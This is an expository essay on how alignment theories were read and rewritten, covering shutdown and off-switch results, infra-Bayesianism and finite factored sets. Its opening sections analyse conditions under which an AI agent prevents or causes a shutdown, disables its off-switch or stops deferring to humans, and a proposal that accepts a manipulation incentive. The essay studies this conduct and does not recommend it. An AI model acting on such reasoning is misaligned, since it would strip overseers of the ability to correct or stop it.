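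The mathematics concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. The first theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better results, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end. If such an agent prefers a lottery it expects without a press of the shutdown button to one it expects after a press, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will cause the press.

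An agent that does neither must therefore have no preference between any such pair. This can't be ordinary indifference. Suppose the agent prefers making ten cars to making five, with no press in either case. If it were indifferent between each of these and being shut down, transitivity would make it indifferent between ten cars and five, which contradicts its preference for ten. But an agent can lack a preference without treating the options as equal. Someone might have no preference between two very different careers, for example, and might still have none after a small pay rise in one of them. The theorem therefore gives designers a reason to consider agents with incomplete preferences.

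In *Shutdown seeking AI*, the philosopher Goldstein (2024) defends a different approach, which is to give an AI the goal of being shut down. This deliberately abandons the third condition of the 2015 paper, and Goldstein argues that the resulting incentive to manipulate people is not so serious. The experimental paper *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning records of an AI agent's behaviour into shutdown tests, cites both the 2015 paper and Thornley's.

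### Checked sooner, or believed more widely?

Within nine months of the off-switch result, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had extended it to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and criticised the original assumptions about both as unrealistic. That work grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series, so its authors already had some familiarity with alignment theory. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that a mistake in the robot's model of human preferences could remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

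A related objection is that the robot has less reason to defer as it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports MIRI's view that nobody knows how to build such systems, or would know how to build them correctly. In the example above, when the robot was evenly divided, it did better to wait for a human who is right 90 percent of the time. Once the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.2, while waiting for the same human is worth about 8.5. Waiting is then better only if the human is right more than about 97 percent of the time.

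*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that deference can fail even with a rational human, if the two sides know different things. A person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code is written for. Code for 2.0 crashes version 1.0. If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 must refuse every time, even when the code would have worked. The pair does better if the assistant runs 1.0 code without asking and asks only about 2.0 code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed uncertainty about the robot's plans as a possible extension eight years earlier.

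In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gave two further reasons why an AI might not defer. First, it might not value learning, since the theorem about free information holds for agents that maximise expected utility but can fail for agents that weigh risk differently. Second, even an AI that values learning might not be certain it would learn people's actual preferences.

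These objections concern the theorem's assumptions and do not refute it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had flagged several of those assumptions themselves. They warned, for instance, that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats that warning and states the other conditions when it cites the result, so the caveats have survived at least some retelling. Russell also presented the approach to general readers in his book *Human Compatible*, so more people have probably met the conclusion than have read the proof.

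The fault that Holtman found in the 2015 correction took nearly five years to appear in print. This fits the idea that critics get to a more readable model sooner, but critics also had less reason to look for further faults in a design its authors had already rejected. Both papers contain small slips. Soares and colleagues write "heads" for "tails" when they return to the coin. In the proof about noisy humans, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the larger of two quantities where they need the smaller, but their resulting formula is correct.

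More recent work combines the two approaches, which suggests that translating between the two languages is not hard for those who try. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, recover the earlier result that a robot must be uncertain about the human's utility, but for humans with limited rationality. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. Nayebi (2026) starts from the five conditions of 2015 and builds on the off-switch game.

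People also formed beliefs about the 2015 paper without reading it. Holtman reports that when he asked people why they thought nobody could build a corrigible agent, they usually answered "because MIRI". He says further questions showed that they had only heard about MIRI's technical papers. One correspondent thought MIRI had proved the task impossible, but the 2015 paper proves only that one approach fails.

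## Infra-Bayesianism: a large theory with few readers

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced on LessWrong in August 2020. The 2015 shutdown paper was short enough for a newcomer to rework, but infra-Bayesianism took many long posts to explain, and even sympathetic readers gave up on them. Kosoy and Appel later restated part of the theory in the terms of an established field, so we can compare how people responded before and after the restatement.

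### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a list, then shifts probability toward the ones that predict well. The usual guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be true, an assumption called realizability. A learner in the real world cannot satisfy this assumption, because an exact description of the world would include the computer it runs on and other systems more complex than the learner.

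Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how badly a Bayesian learner can predict when none of its hypotheses is true. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which is tolerable. But suppose the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but every flip in the next run lands on the other side. More data never corrects this error, although the pattern is easy to describe.

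Kosoy and Appel respond by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Kosoy, gives the example "every other bit is a 0", which leaves the remaining bits open. A learner could come to rely on this pattern even if no program could compute the other bits. But a partial hypothesis is compatible with many probability distributions, so the learner needs a way to make decisions using the whole set.

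### Judging a set by its worst case

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportion. If q is the chance of drawing black, the possible distributions are

p(red) = 1/3, p(black) = q, p(yellow) = 2/3 − q,

with q anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A closed convex set of distributions like this one is a credal set. The rule is to value a payoff f by its lowest expected value in the set C:

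E_C[f] = min { E_p[f] : p in C }.

A bet that pays $1 on red is worth 1/3 whatever q is. The same bet on black has a guaranteed value of 0 because the urn might contain no black balls, and the same goes for yellow. But a bet that pays $1 on either black or yellow is worth 2/3. The combined bet is therefore worth more than the sum of the two separate bets, whereas with ordinary probabilities the two amounts would be equal.

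Many people bet in roughly this way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a version with two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability for red explains this, because a lower probability of red means a higher probability of black.

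The 2020 posts use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst distribution in the set. The agent does not have to believe that anyone is working against it. Planning for the worst case guarantees the agent a minimum result, and it will do better in a more favorable environment.

### Why plans fall apart after an update

The difficulty comes when the agent learns something. Suppose you will be told only whether the ball is yellow. If it is, you receive $1. If it isn't, you choose between a $1 bet on red and a $1 bet on black. If you plan to choose red, you are paid on red or yellow, and your chance of winning is at least 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. If you plan to choose black, you are paid on black or yellow, and your chance is 2/3, so you plan to choose black.

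You then hear that the ball is not yellow. The obvious update applies the usual rule of conditional probability to every distribution in the set:

- p(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1
- p(black | not yellow) = q / (1/3 + q), which ranges from 0 to 2/3

The worst cases are now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so you switch to red and abandon your plan, even though it already allowed for this news.

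The update threw away the fact that the urns with few black balls are also the ones in which you were likely to collect the $1 for yellow. The repair is to keep, for each q, the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible and to add a constant for what you would have earned, on average, in the branch that did not happen. Here the constant is 2/3 − q. The values become

- red: min over q of [ 1/3 + (2/3 − q) ] = 1/3
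- black: min over q of [ q + (2/3 − q) ] = 2/3

and you stay with black. If yellow had paid nothing, the constant would be zero and red would be the better choice both before and after the news. Diffractor and Kosoy make the same argument with a coin and two possible schemes for rewarding guesses about it.

In general, the theory replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b), where m is a measure (probabilities that need not add up to 1) and b is the extra constant. A set B of such pairs gives a payoff f the value

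E_B(f) = min { m(f) + b : (m, b) in B },

where m(f) is the total of f weighted by m. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of these pairs that satisfies some further conditions. One of them fixes the scale, so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1.

### New names for partly old ideas

Most of the vocabulary has a near equivalent in older fields:

| Infra-Bayesian term | Meaning | Nearest standard term |
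|---|---|---|
| Murphy | whatever picks the worst case | nature, or the opponent in a zero-sum game |
| Crisp infradistribution | a closed convex set of distributions | credal set |
| a-measure | a pair (m, b) | affine function of the payoffs |
| E_B(f), for a crisp B | the lowest expected payoff | lower prevision |
| Belief function, later "law" | the set of results each policy might lead to | set-valued model |
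| Infrakernel | the set of distributions the next state may follow | transition rule of a robust Markov decision process |

Some of these choices probably hindered readers more than they helped. "Belief function" already had a different meaning in the study of imprecise probability, where Glenn Shafer had used the term since the 1970s. The early posts also build on "sa-measures", which allow m to be negative in places if b is large enough to compensate. Diffractor and Kosoy say readers can ignore the negative parts because they appear only in intermediate steps.

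The main idea of infra-Bayesianism comes from imprecise probability, as the first sentence of the introduction acknowledges. Kosoy repeated this on the alignment research podcast AXRP, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), adding that mostly decision theorists and economists had used these concepts. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that someone who obeys certain axioms, weaker than those behind expected utility, will act as though judging each option by its expected utility under the worst distribution in a set. Economists call this maxmin expected utility.

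Infra-Bayesianism's fix for updating also predates the theory. In a 2022 discussion, one reader said that researchers in imprecise probability had never found a good update rule and that infra-Bayesianism supplied one. One of the theory's two authors replied that the correct rule was already in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who stated it as a ranking of actions, without measures or extra constants. The author said the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and the consequences of doing so.

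Engineers had also studied worst-case decisions over time. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, they fix only a set of distributions, and the next state may be drawn from any of them. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, explain that most earlier work on learning in this setting assumes the agent can train in a good simulator, and that the set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the simulator's. Infra-Bayesian agents have to learn in the uncertain world itself, and their sets can have other shapes.

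A part of the theory with less precedent handles situations in which the world responds to a prediction of the agent's action. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Kosoy and Appel use one hypothesis for each possible prediction and add a rule that an agent who defies the prediction receives an infinite reward. Murphy picks the hypothesis that gives the agent the least reward, so he always picks the one in which the prediction is right. Taking only the closed box then guarantees the agent $1,000,000, while taking both guarantees only $1,000. Kosoy and Appel call this the Nirvana trick. One of them later wrote that it had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that followed directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

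### Who got through the posts

Diffractor and Kosoy warned that the posts piled new concepts on top of one another and that nobody could read them in a single sitting. They offered a group reading on a chat server. By May 2026, LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page showed 62 comments on the introduction, 20 on the post that sets out the basic theory, 7 on the decision theory post, and 1 on a further post, from December 2020. Five posts of proofs had none. Some people may have asked questions in the reading group, and proofs rarely attract much discussion, but there is no sign in these counts that anyone outside the group was checking the details.

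Adam Shimi's "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped", a guide from January 2021, praised the posts' intuitive explanations. He attributed the difficulty to the theory's complexity and to links to earlier research that the posts mentioned only briefly or left implicit. He wasn't sure he understood every result. He pointed out that with finitely many outcomes, the construction reduces to points in ordinary space and linear algebra. The posts treat infinite sets of outcomes from the start, which brings in functional analysis, so readers have to get through the hardest mathematics before seeing a case like the urn.

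In March 2022 Abram Demski, a co-author of the theory of bounded inductive rationality, advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism. In *Job Offering*, he wrote that several people had "bounced off" the existing accounts and that he was tempted to call the experience nearly universal. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but still could not confidently use the ideas in his own research. This is strong evidence that the accounts are hard to read, because Demski had the background and thought infra-Bayesianism very promising.

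The replies to the advertisement describe several obstacles. One reader had searched for lectures on "inframeasure theory", found none, and only then realised that the posts were original research, not an account of an existing subject. That reader still could not say in words what an inframeasure was. Another wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages, and cited logical induction as a theory whose main idea people can grasp from a short version. A third, who had a background in mathematics, had also given up on the posts. This reader found it hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about, a problem that better notation would not have done much to solve.

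Demski did hire someone, and more rewrites were already appearing. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022) used pictures and high-school mathematics. After hearing that the work was "quite a formidable body" to get through, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) published *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, a set of problems for people who wanted to write their own proofs. Several readers said an earlier episode of the podcast AXRP (2021) had helped them, and one thought it was the first thing on the subject they had not given up on. In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and others added $980. No entry did exactly that, so he paid David Matolcsi three quarters of the money for a non-technical introduction.

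On LessWrong, the job advertisement and a beginners' video series each received more votes than the authors' introduction. Evidently many people wanted to understand the theory but had not managed to.

### Doubts about what the theory achieves

Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism during a training programme for alignment researchers. In February 2023 he published "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" and a technical companion, "Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism". He understood the notation, and his objections in the companion are about how much the theorems guarantee.

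He begins with a weakness of ordinary learning theory. A learner repeatedly picks one of two actions, one of which is always worse. Under every hypothesis, the observations are random, with fixed probabilities for each action. One policy takes the worse action while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the better action when the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis the pattern soon breaks, so the policy loses almost nothing and counts as a successful learner. But if the observations actually alternate forever, the policy never stops taking the worse action.

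Partial hypotheses help with this if one of them roughly fits the world. Suppose observations are harmful on exactly the turns whose numbers are square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1), which is about 61 percent of turns. A simple law could make every turn divisible by 4 or 9 harmless and leave the rest to Murphy, who could then make up to 67 percent of turns harmful. If a policy took the worse action whenever it saw the square-free pattern, Murphy would produce that pattern, accepting 6 percentage points fewer harmful turns to provoke a mistake on every turn. The policy would do badly under this law, so a learner that does well under it cannot have this fault. A learner whose hypotheses are ordinary finite-state models lacks this protection.

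But the protection depends on having a law that accounts for most of the good things that happen. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and otherwise expects the worst. When the rain stops, it concludes that Murphy is trying to trick it into touching the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more than an unburned hand, so a trick no longer explains them, none of its hypotheses fit, and nothing in the theory stops it from touching the stove. He admitted the story is somewhat unfair. He judged the provable guarantees "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones, and did not know how detailed the laws would have to be. In a later post he argued that, under some further assumptions, the approach leads to agents that cannot treat any event as having negative value, so creating suffering would not count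 against a plan.

Kosoy replied to selected points in the review, and mostly defended the general approach. She answered the worry that real AI systems are too messy for idealised models by arguing that neural networks seem inscrutable because of our present ignorance, not because of a property of the networks. She argued that many different algorithms can meet the same standard of performance, and that the networks behind current language models are approximately Bayesian, whatever their internal structure, if they meet it for some natural starting beliefs. She thought it very likely that they do, but conceded that finding those beliefs is difficult. The exchange did not concern the notation, and a clearer introduction would not have settled it.

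Readers reported few outright mistakes. One of the authors made the correction about Gilboa and Schmeidler, which concerned who had found the update rule first. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023), by researchers on the same training programme as Matolcsi, reports several failed attempts to repair a gap that Kosoy had already noted in a proposed logic for these beliefs, where certain maps are not continuous. Since so few people seem to have read the proofs, the lack of reported errors is weak evidence that there are none.

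### The theory restated for learning theorists

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* is Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Her adviser was Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a co-author of a standard textbook on machine learning. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the result of that choice. The first dozen or so pages cover textbook results about bandits, zero-sum games and credal sets, before any new material. The abstract also explains that the setting is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game in which an adversary chooses from the distributions that each option allows. Wentworth had offered money for such an explanation a year earlier.

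One of Kosoy's examples is a city that chooses new traffic light settings each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. The usual random model does not fit because no fixed distribution describes the split. Standard adversarial models require the reward to depend on the settings in a regular way, but drivers might abruptly change route when a red light becomes slightly too long. The thesis instead assumes only that the average total is constant, and its method learns that total.

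The measure of success is regret against the best guarantee. If f(a) is the worst-case expected reward of option a, the regret after N days is

N · max_a f(a) − (expected total reward),

in whichever permitted environment makes this largest. Kosoy proves that her algorithm's regret grows roughly like √N, so running it a hundred times longer cuts the average daily shortfall to about a tenth. This is a modest target, since it compares the learner with what it could have guaranteed and not with what would have worked best in hindsight.

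The 2025 paper covers a much wider class of problems. It extends the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how hard a problem is to learn. The reasoning behind the coefficient is that each choice should either earn nearly the best reward or help to tell the remaining hypotheses apart. To adapt it, Appel and Kosoy needed a distance between sets of distributions that takes account of direction:

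D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of [ min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν) ].

Suppose the learner believes that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.5, and a hypothesis allows anything from 0.3 to 0.7. If distance is the difference between chances, the distance from belief to hypothesis is zero, because the hypothesis allows every chance the learner believes possible. The distance from hypothesis to belief is 0.2, because the hypothesis allows chances as high as 0.7 and the learner's range ends at 0.5. The learner's estimates come from an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, much as in logical induction.

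Using established terms also let Appel and Kosoy compare their results directly with other people's. Tian and colleagues had studied learning in robust Markov decision processes in 2020, although they presented it as work on games between several agents. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, their regret bound was of order H² · (SAT²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. Appel and Kosoy's bound is H · (S³AT)^(1/2), which is smaller once T exceeds about S⁷A/H⁶. They also improve on the thesis in one class of problems, where regret now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well.

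The rewriting also changed the theory, so a before-and-after comparison does not fully isolate the effect of clearer writing. Both works use plain credal sets, without the extra constant for branches that did not happen. They are easier for outsiders to read partly because they leave out the theory's most unusual component. In the 2022 discussion, one of the authors had already doubted whether a good update rule was as important as good learning algorithms, and whether the theory needed infradistributions in their full generality. The thesis is still long, at more than 160 pages, most of them proofs.

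MIRI and then CORAL, where Kosoy directs research, funded a new series of introductory posts. Gelb's first post explains the appeal of credal sets with a bet. Two yes-or-no questions each have an even chance of "yes". A powerful predictor chooses which one to ask, and a correct answer wins $1.10 while a wrong one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that his answers have no effect on the truth, considers the bet slightly favourable and accepts. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the predictor asks one he will get wrong. His average result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of about 48 cents. Ingrid considers every way the predictor might choose its question, sees that in the worst case she would lose money on average, and declines.

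Because the post was clear, readers could check its argument in the comments, which seldom happened with the 2020 posts. One reader called it the best explanation they had seen. Another questioned whether a learner always needs to simulate something exactly to learn it. Their example was an unknown function that takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a learner can tell them apart by asking about a fully connected network of n points, for which the answers are n and 1. The person who replied accepted the point but thought such examples contrived, and found it extremely implausible that one hypothesis class could be possible to specify in practice, feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the real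 universe. The introduction to the 2020 posts now has a note directing beginners to Gelb's series, because the original "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy".

Other fields have responded little. In *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) shared Demski's advertisement with a forum for category theorists and suggested that they might notice flaws in the theory's abstractions, but the thread shows no replies. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry, last revised in May 2023, is a few sentences long and classes the theory under imprecise probability. The LessWrong announcements of the thesis and the 2025 paper, which put "infra-Bayesian" back into the titles, drew six and four comments respectively. Kosoy's adviser, Shalev-Shwartz, urged her to add examples to the thesis. The people she thanks for finding errors in it are Appel and Marcus Ogren, who has himself written about infra-Bayesianism.

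## Finite factored sets and the campaign for expository rewrites

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published "Call for Distillers", an appeal for people to explain other researchers' work. He wrote that many technical alignment researchers are mediocre or worse at explaining their results clearly, and that explaining is slow even for those who do it well. He published one of his own posts about two months after working out the rough mathematics, and he still could not explain well why the result was interesting.

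Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller picks published work and explains it, as Rob Miles does in his YouTube videos. An adjunct distiller works alongside a particular researcher, as Mark Xu had done with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth thought few people could invent new examples and find the intuitive story behind a body of mathematics.

### A contest and a course

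A student group at Berkeley soon ran a contest. *Calling for Student Submissions* invited entries from students at any university and offered a list of articles to explain. The contest drew 48 entries from students at 26 universities. Two of the five judges, all of whom worked on alignment, scored each entry. First prize went to Adam Khoja of Berkeley for "Understanding Selection Theorems", which explains a research programme that Wentworth had proposed. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with an explanation of a mainstream machine-learning paper, "Universal Adversarial Perturbations". Six more entrants won $500 each and nine won $250 each.

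The judges scored understanding, clarity, length, originality and accessibility. These criteria are reasonable, but they don't show whether readers could then use the result. The organiser, who had not studied computer science, found the entries helpful and knew a couple of other people who also found them helpful. Beyond that, the organiser judged the contest mainly as a way of finding promising people. Most of the Berkeley entrants were new to the group, and the overall winner seemed to be at about the right level for an alignment research training programme.

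*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* introduced a six-week course that began in September 2022, with groups of three or four participants and a facilitator. One reader thought the syllabus started too theoretically and suggested that participants write a short explanation in the first week, get feedback and revise it.

### Is explaining a separate job?

Wentworth's post had asked for skilled distillers, but contests and courses mostly produced distillations. One reader of the post later said that some of the rewrites that followed were great but many seemed "kinda meh". This reader had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. Beginners had been writing explanations as a way to learn, which was sensible for them but made the good ones harder to find.

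Others doubted that explaining was a distinct activity. One reader argued that researchers also spend much of their time reading something confusing until it makes sense, and that someone preparing to teach a result may discover it is wrong, which is original research. Another thought people saw explaining as a separate job because they pictured alignment theory as a set of finished theorems that only needed better prose. If the field is closer to a long argument, with replies and retractions, then explaining is part of that argument. A third objected that "distillation" suggests boiling something down, when authors can often state their main idea in a few sentences and readers need the missing steps filled in.

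Language models have since made some of this work much easier. By 2026, a reader stuck on a definition could ask a model for an example or a translation into another field's terms and get one in seconds. In Olah and Carter's formula, this reduces the effort each reader needs without requiring more from the author. Models are less helpful for deciding whether a long preprint is worth reading, and they can explain a false theorem as fluently as a true one. It is too early to tell whether such explanations have brought alignment theory more users.

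The contest therefore provides little evidence about whether rewriting a theory changes who uses it. Finite factored sets are a better test, because the theory exists in several versions and some of the people who explained it went on to develop it.

### Starting without a list of variables

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) set out a theory that Garrabrant, the lead author of the logical induction paper, had first presented in forum posts. He was responding to Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which represents variables as points in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Each graph implies that certain variables are independent, so one can often work out which way some of the arrows point by checking which independences hold in the data.

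Pearl's method needs someone to choose the variables first. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom may reason well about the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and to consider every variable definable on them. But many of these variables are functions of one another, and Pearl's graphs handle such relationships badly.

A variable sorts outcomes into groups, so Garrabrant treats it as a partition of the set of outcomes. A factorization is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one group from each always picks out exactly one outcome. For example, a deck of 52 cards factors into suit and rank, because each combination of suit and rank identifies one card. A finite factored set is a finite set with a chosen factorization.

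Most sets can be factored in many ways. A set of four elements has four factorizations, including the trivial one, whose only factor puts each element in its own part. A set of six has 61, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list these numbers, and he added them in April 2021.

The rest of the theory depends on one definition. The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. In the deck of cards, the history of "red or black" is {suit}, the history of "ace or not" is {rank}, and the history of "ace of spades or not" is {suit, rank}. Then:

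- X and Y are orthogonal if H(X) and H(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if H(X) is contained in H(Y), and strictly before Y if H(Y) also contains something more.

"Red or black" is strictly before "ace of spades or not" because the suit alone answers the first question, while answering the second for every possible card requires both the suit and the rank.

Garrabrant's main theorem connects these definitions to statistics. Two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other. A version of the theorem also covers independence given a third variable.

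### Which bit came first?

Suppose we observe pairs of bits. Let X be the first bit and Y the second, and let V be "X XOR Y", which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The four outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | X | Y | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |

The bits differ 40 percent of the time both when X is 0 (0.28 out of 0.70) and when X is 1 (0.12 out of 0.30), so X and V are independent. X and Y are dependent, because Y is 1 in 40 percent of cases when X is 0 and 60 percent when X is 1.

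If the independence of X and V reflects orthogonality, it follows that X is strictly before Y:

1. Y and V together determine X, so H(X) is contained in H(Y) ∪ H(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so H(X) and H(V) have nothing in common. All of H(X) must therefore lie in H(Y).
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning all of H(V) lies in H(Y).
4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X).

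The argument holds for every factored set that could underlie the data, including those with hidden factors that the two bits do not fully determine. The simplest such set has X and V as its factors. The first bit is chosen, and a separate choice determines whether it is flipped to produce the second.

A graph containing only X and Y cannot show which comes first, because an arrow in either direction implies only that the two are related. Garrabrant's method finds the order because it also uses V, a variable that was not on the list.

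The conclusion is not certain. A process that chose Y first could produce the same table if it set Y to 1 with probability 0.46, then set X to 1 with probability about 0.39 when Y was 1 and about 0.22 when Y was 0. But a slight change to any one of these numbers would make X and V dependent. The inference assumes that the observed independence is not a coincidence of this kind, and Pearl's method needs a similar assumption.

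Garrabrant also interprets the example without reference to time. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented odd concepts such as "grue" to ask why some ways of classifying things seem more natural than others. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. One could call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Number and colour then correspond to X and V, and bleen-or-grue corresponds to Y. The theory gives a precise sense in which number and colour are more basic than bleen-or-grue.

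The method fails for two independent fair coins. X, Y and V are then pairwise independent, so the argument above puts X strictly before Y and, with X and Y swapped, Y strictly before X. No factored set fits these data. Garrabrant acknowledged that the theory had no reasonable way to handle four equally likely outcomes. This mattered to him because he expected such cases to come up often in one application he hoped for, which was finding something like causal order among the mathematical statements to which a logical inductor assigns probabilities. He also did not know whether any algorithm could always decide, from a list of independences, whether one variable must come before another.

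### From partitions to random variables

The preprint's definitions are short, but they look strange to a statistician. They use partitions instead of random variables. Garrabrant writes the finer of two partitions as the greater one, which he says is the less standard choice, because he thinks of a finer partition as a greater ability to tell things apart. A "chimera function" builds a new element by taking some factors from one element and the rest from another. Conditioning on an event requires "subpartitions", which divide only part of the set. In the introduction, Garrabrant compares the theory with Pearl's and then writes "we take our leave of Pearl". A causality researcher therefore has to learn the theory before seeing in detail how it relates to their own.

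Magdalena Wache wrote a more visual introduction, "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures". She then wrote most of a new paper on the theory for researchers on causality. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, describe it as a reframing of the 2021 work. They replaced most of the vocabulary:

| 2021 preprint | 2024 paper |
|---|---|
| Factored set | Factored space, a product of smaller sample spaces |
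| Partition | Random variable |
| Factor | Background variable |
| X is coarser than Y | X is a deterministic function of Y |
| Orthogonality | Structural independence |
| Time | Structural time |
| Fundamental theorem | Soundness and completeness theorem |

The 2024 paper keeps the term "history" and takes "background variable" from Pearl's models. The name of its main theorem also gives causality researchers a reason to read it, because they already know a soundness and completeness theorem for d-separation, the rule for reading independences off a graph. The new theorem extends that result to variables that are functions of one another.

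The paper opens with a problem such readers will recognise, in which X is a list of measurements, Y is their average, and Z is a noisy reading of Y. Once you know the average, the individual measurements add no information about Z. The average also adds none once you know the measurements, because they determine it. If a causal graph represented both facts through d-separation, it would also imply that Z is unrelated to both X and Y, which is false. So no causal graph represents all the independences correctly. The same problem arises whenever someone describes a system at two levels at once, such as the energies of gas particles and the temperature of the gas.

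Garrabrant and colleagues then show how to convert any causal graph into a factored space. For example, if A and B are yes-or-no variables with an arrow from A to B, the space has one factor for A, one for the value B would take if A were "no", and one for the value B would take if A were "yes". The history of A contains only the first factor and the history of B contains all three, so A is strictly before B. In general, the conversion preserves both d-separation and the order of ancestors in the graph. A reader who knows causal graphs can therefore treat the theory of finite factored sets as an extension of causal graph theory.

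The paper also explains why structural independence is stricter than ordinary independence. If someone encrypts a message by XORing it with random bits, the result is statistically independent of the message, yet its history includes the message's. With two fair coins, the first coin is independent of the XOR of both, but only because the coins are exactly fair. A 51 percent bias in the second coin destroys the independence. (A bias in the first coin alone would not.)

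The related-work section compares the theory with several approaches that the preprint's introduction does not mention. One is a 2017 method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that infers causal structure from independences between functions of variables. It covers only two binary variables, the setting of Garrabrant's two-bit example. Related work already existed, as defensive forecasting did for logical induction, but this time the rewrite cited it.

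### What the rewrite changed

The rewrites most clearly affected the people developing the theory. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Matthias Mayer recast Garrabrant's ideas in the new formalism and found a more elegant proof of the main theorem, and Wache clarified the relationship to causal graphs. Wache had begun by explaining the theory and became one of its authors, and writing for a different audience led to the new proof. This supports the critics who said that explaining is part of research.

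The rewrite is weaker evidence that notation had kept outsiders away. It did involve people at universities. Leon Lang of the University of Amsterdam worked on the exposition of the proof, and Holger Dell, a computer scientist in Frankfurt and Copenhagen, advised on the paper and edited it. But Wache and Mayer both had MIRI affiliations, and all of these people were helping to write the paper. It would be stronger evidence if a causality researcher with no link to the project read the 2024 version and used it to prove something.

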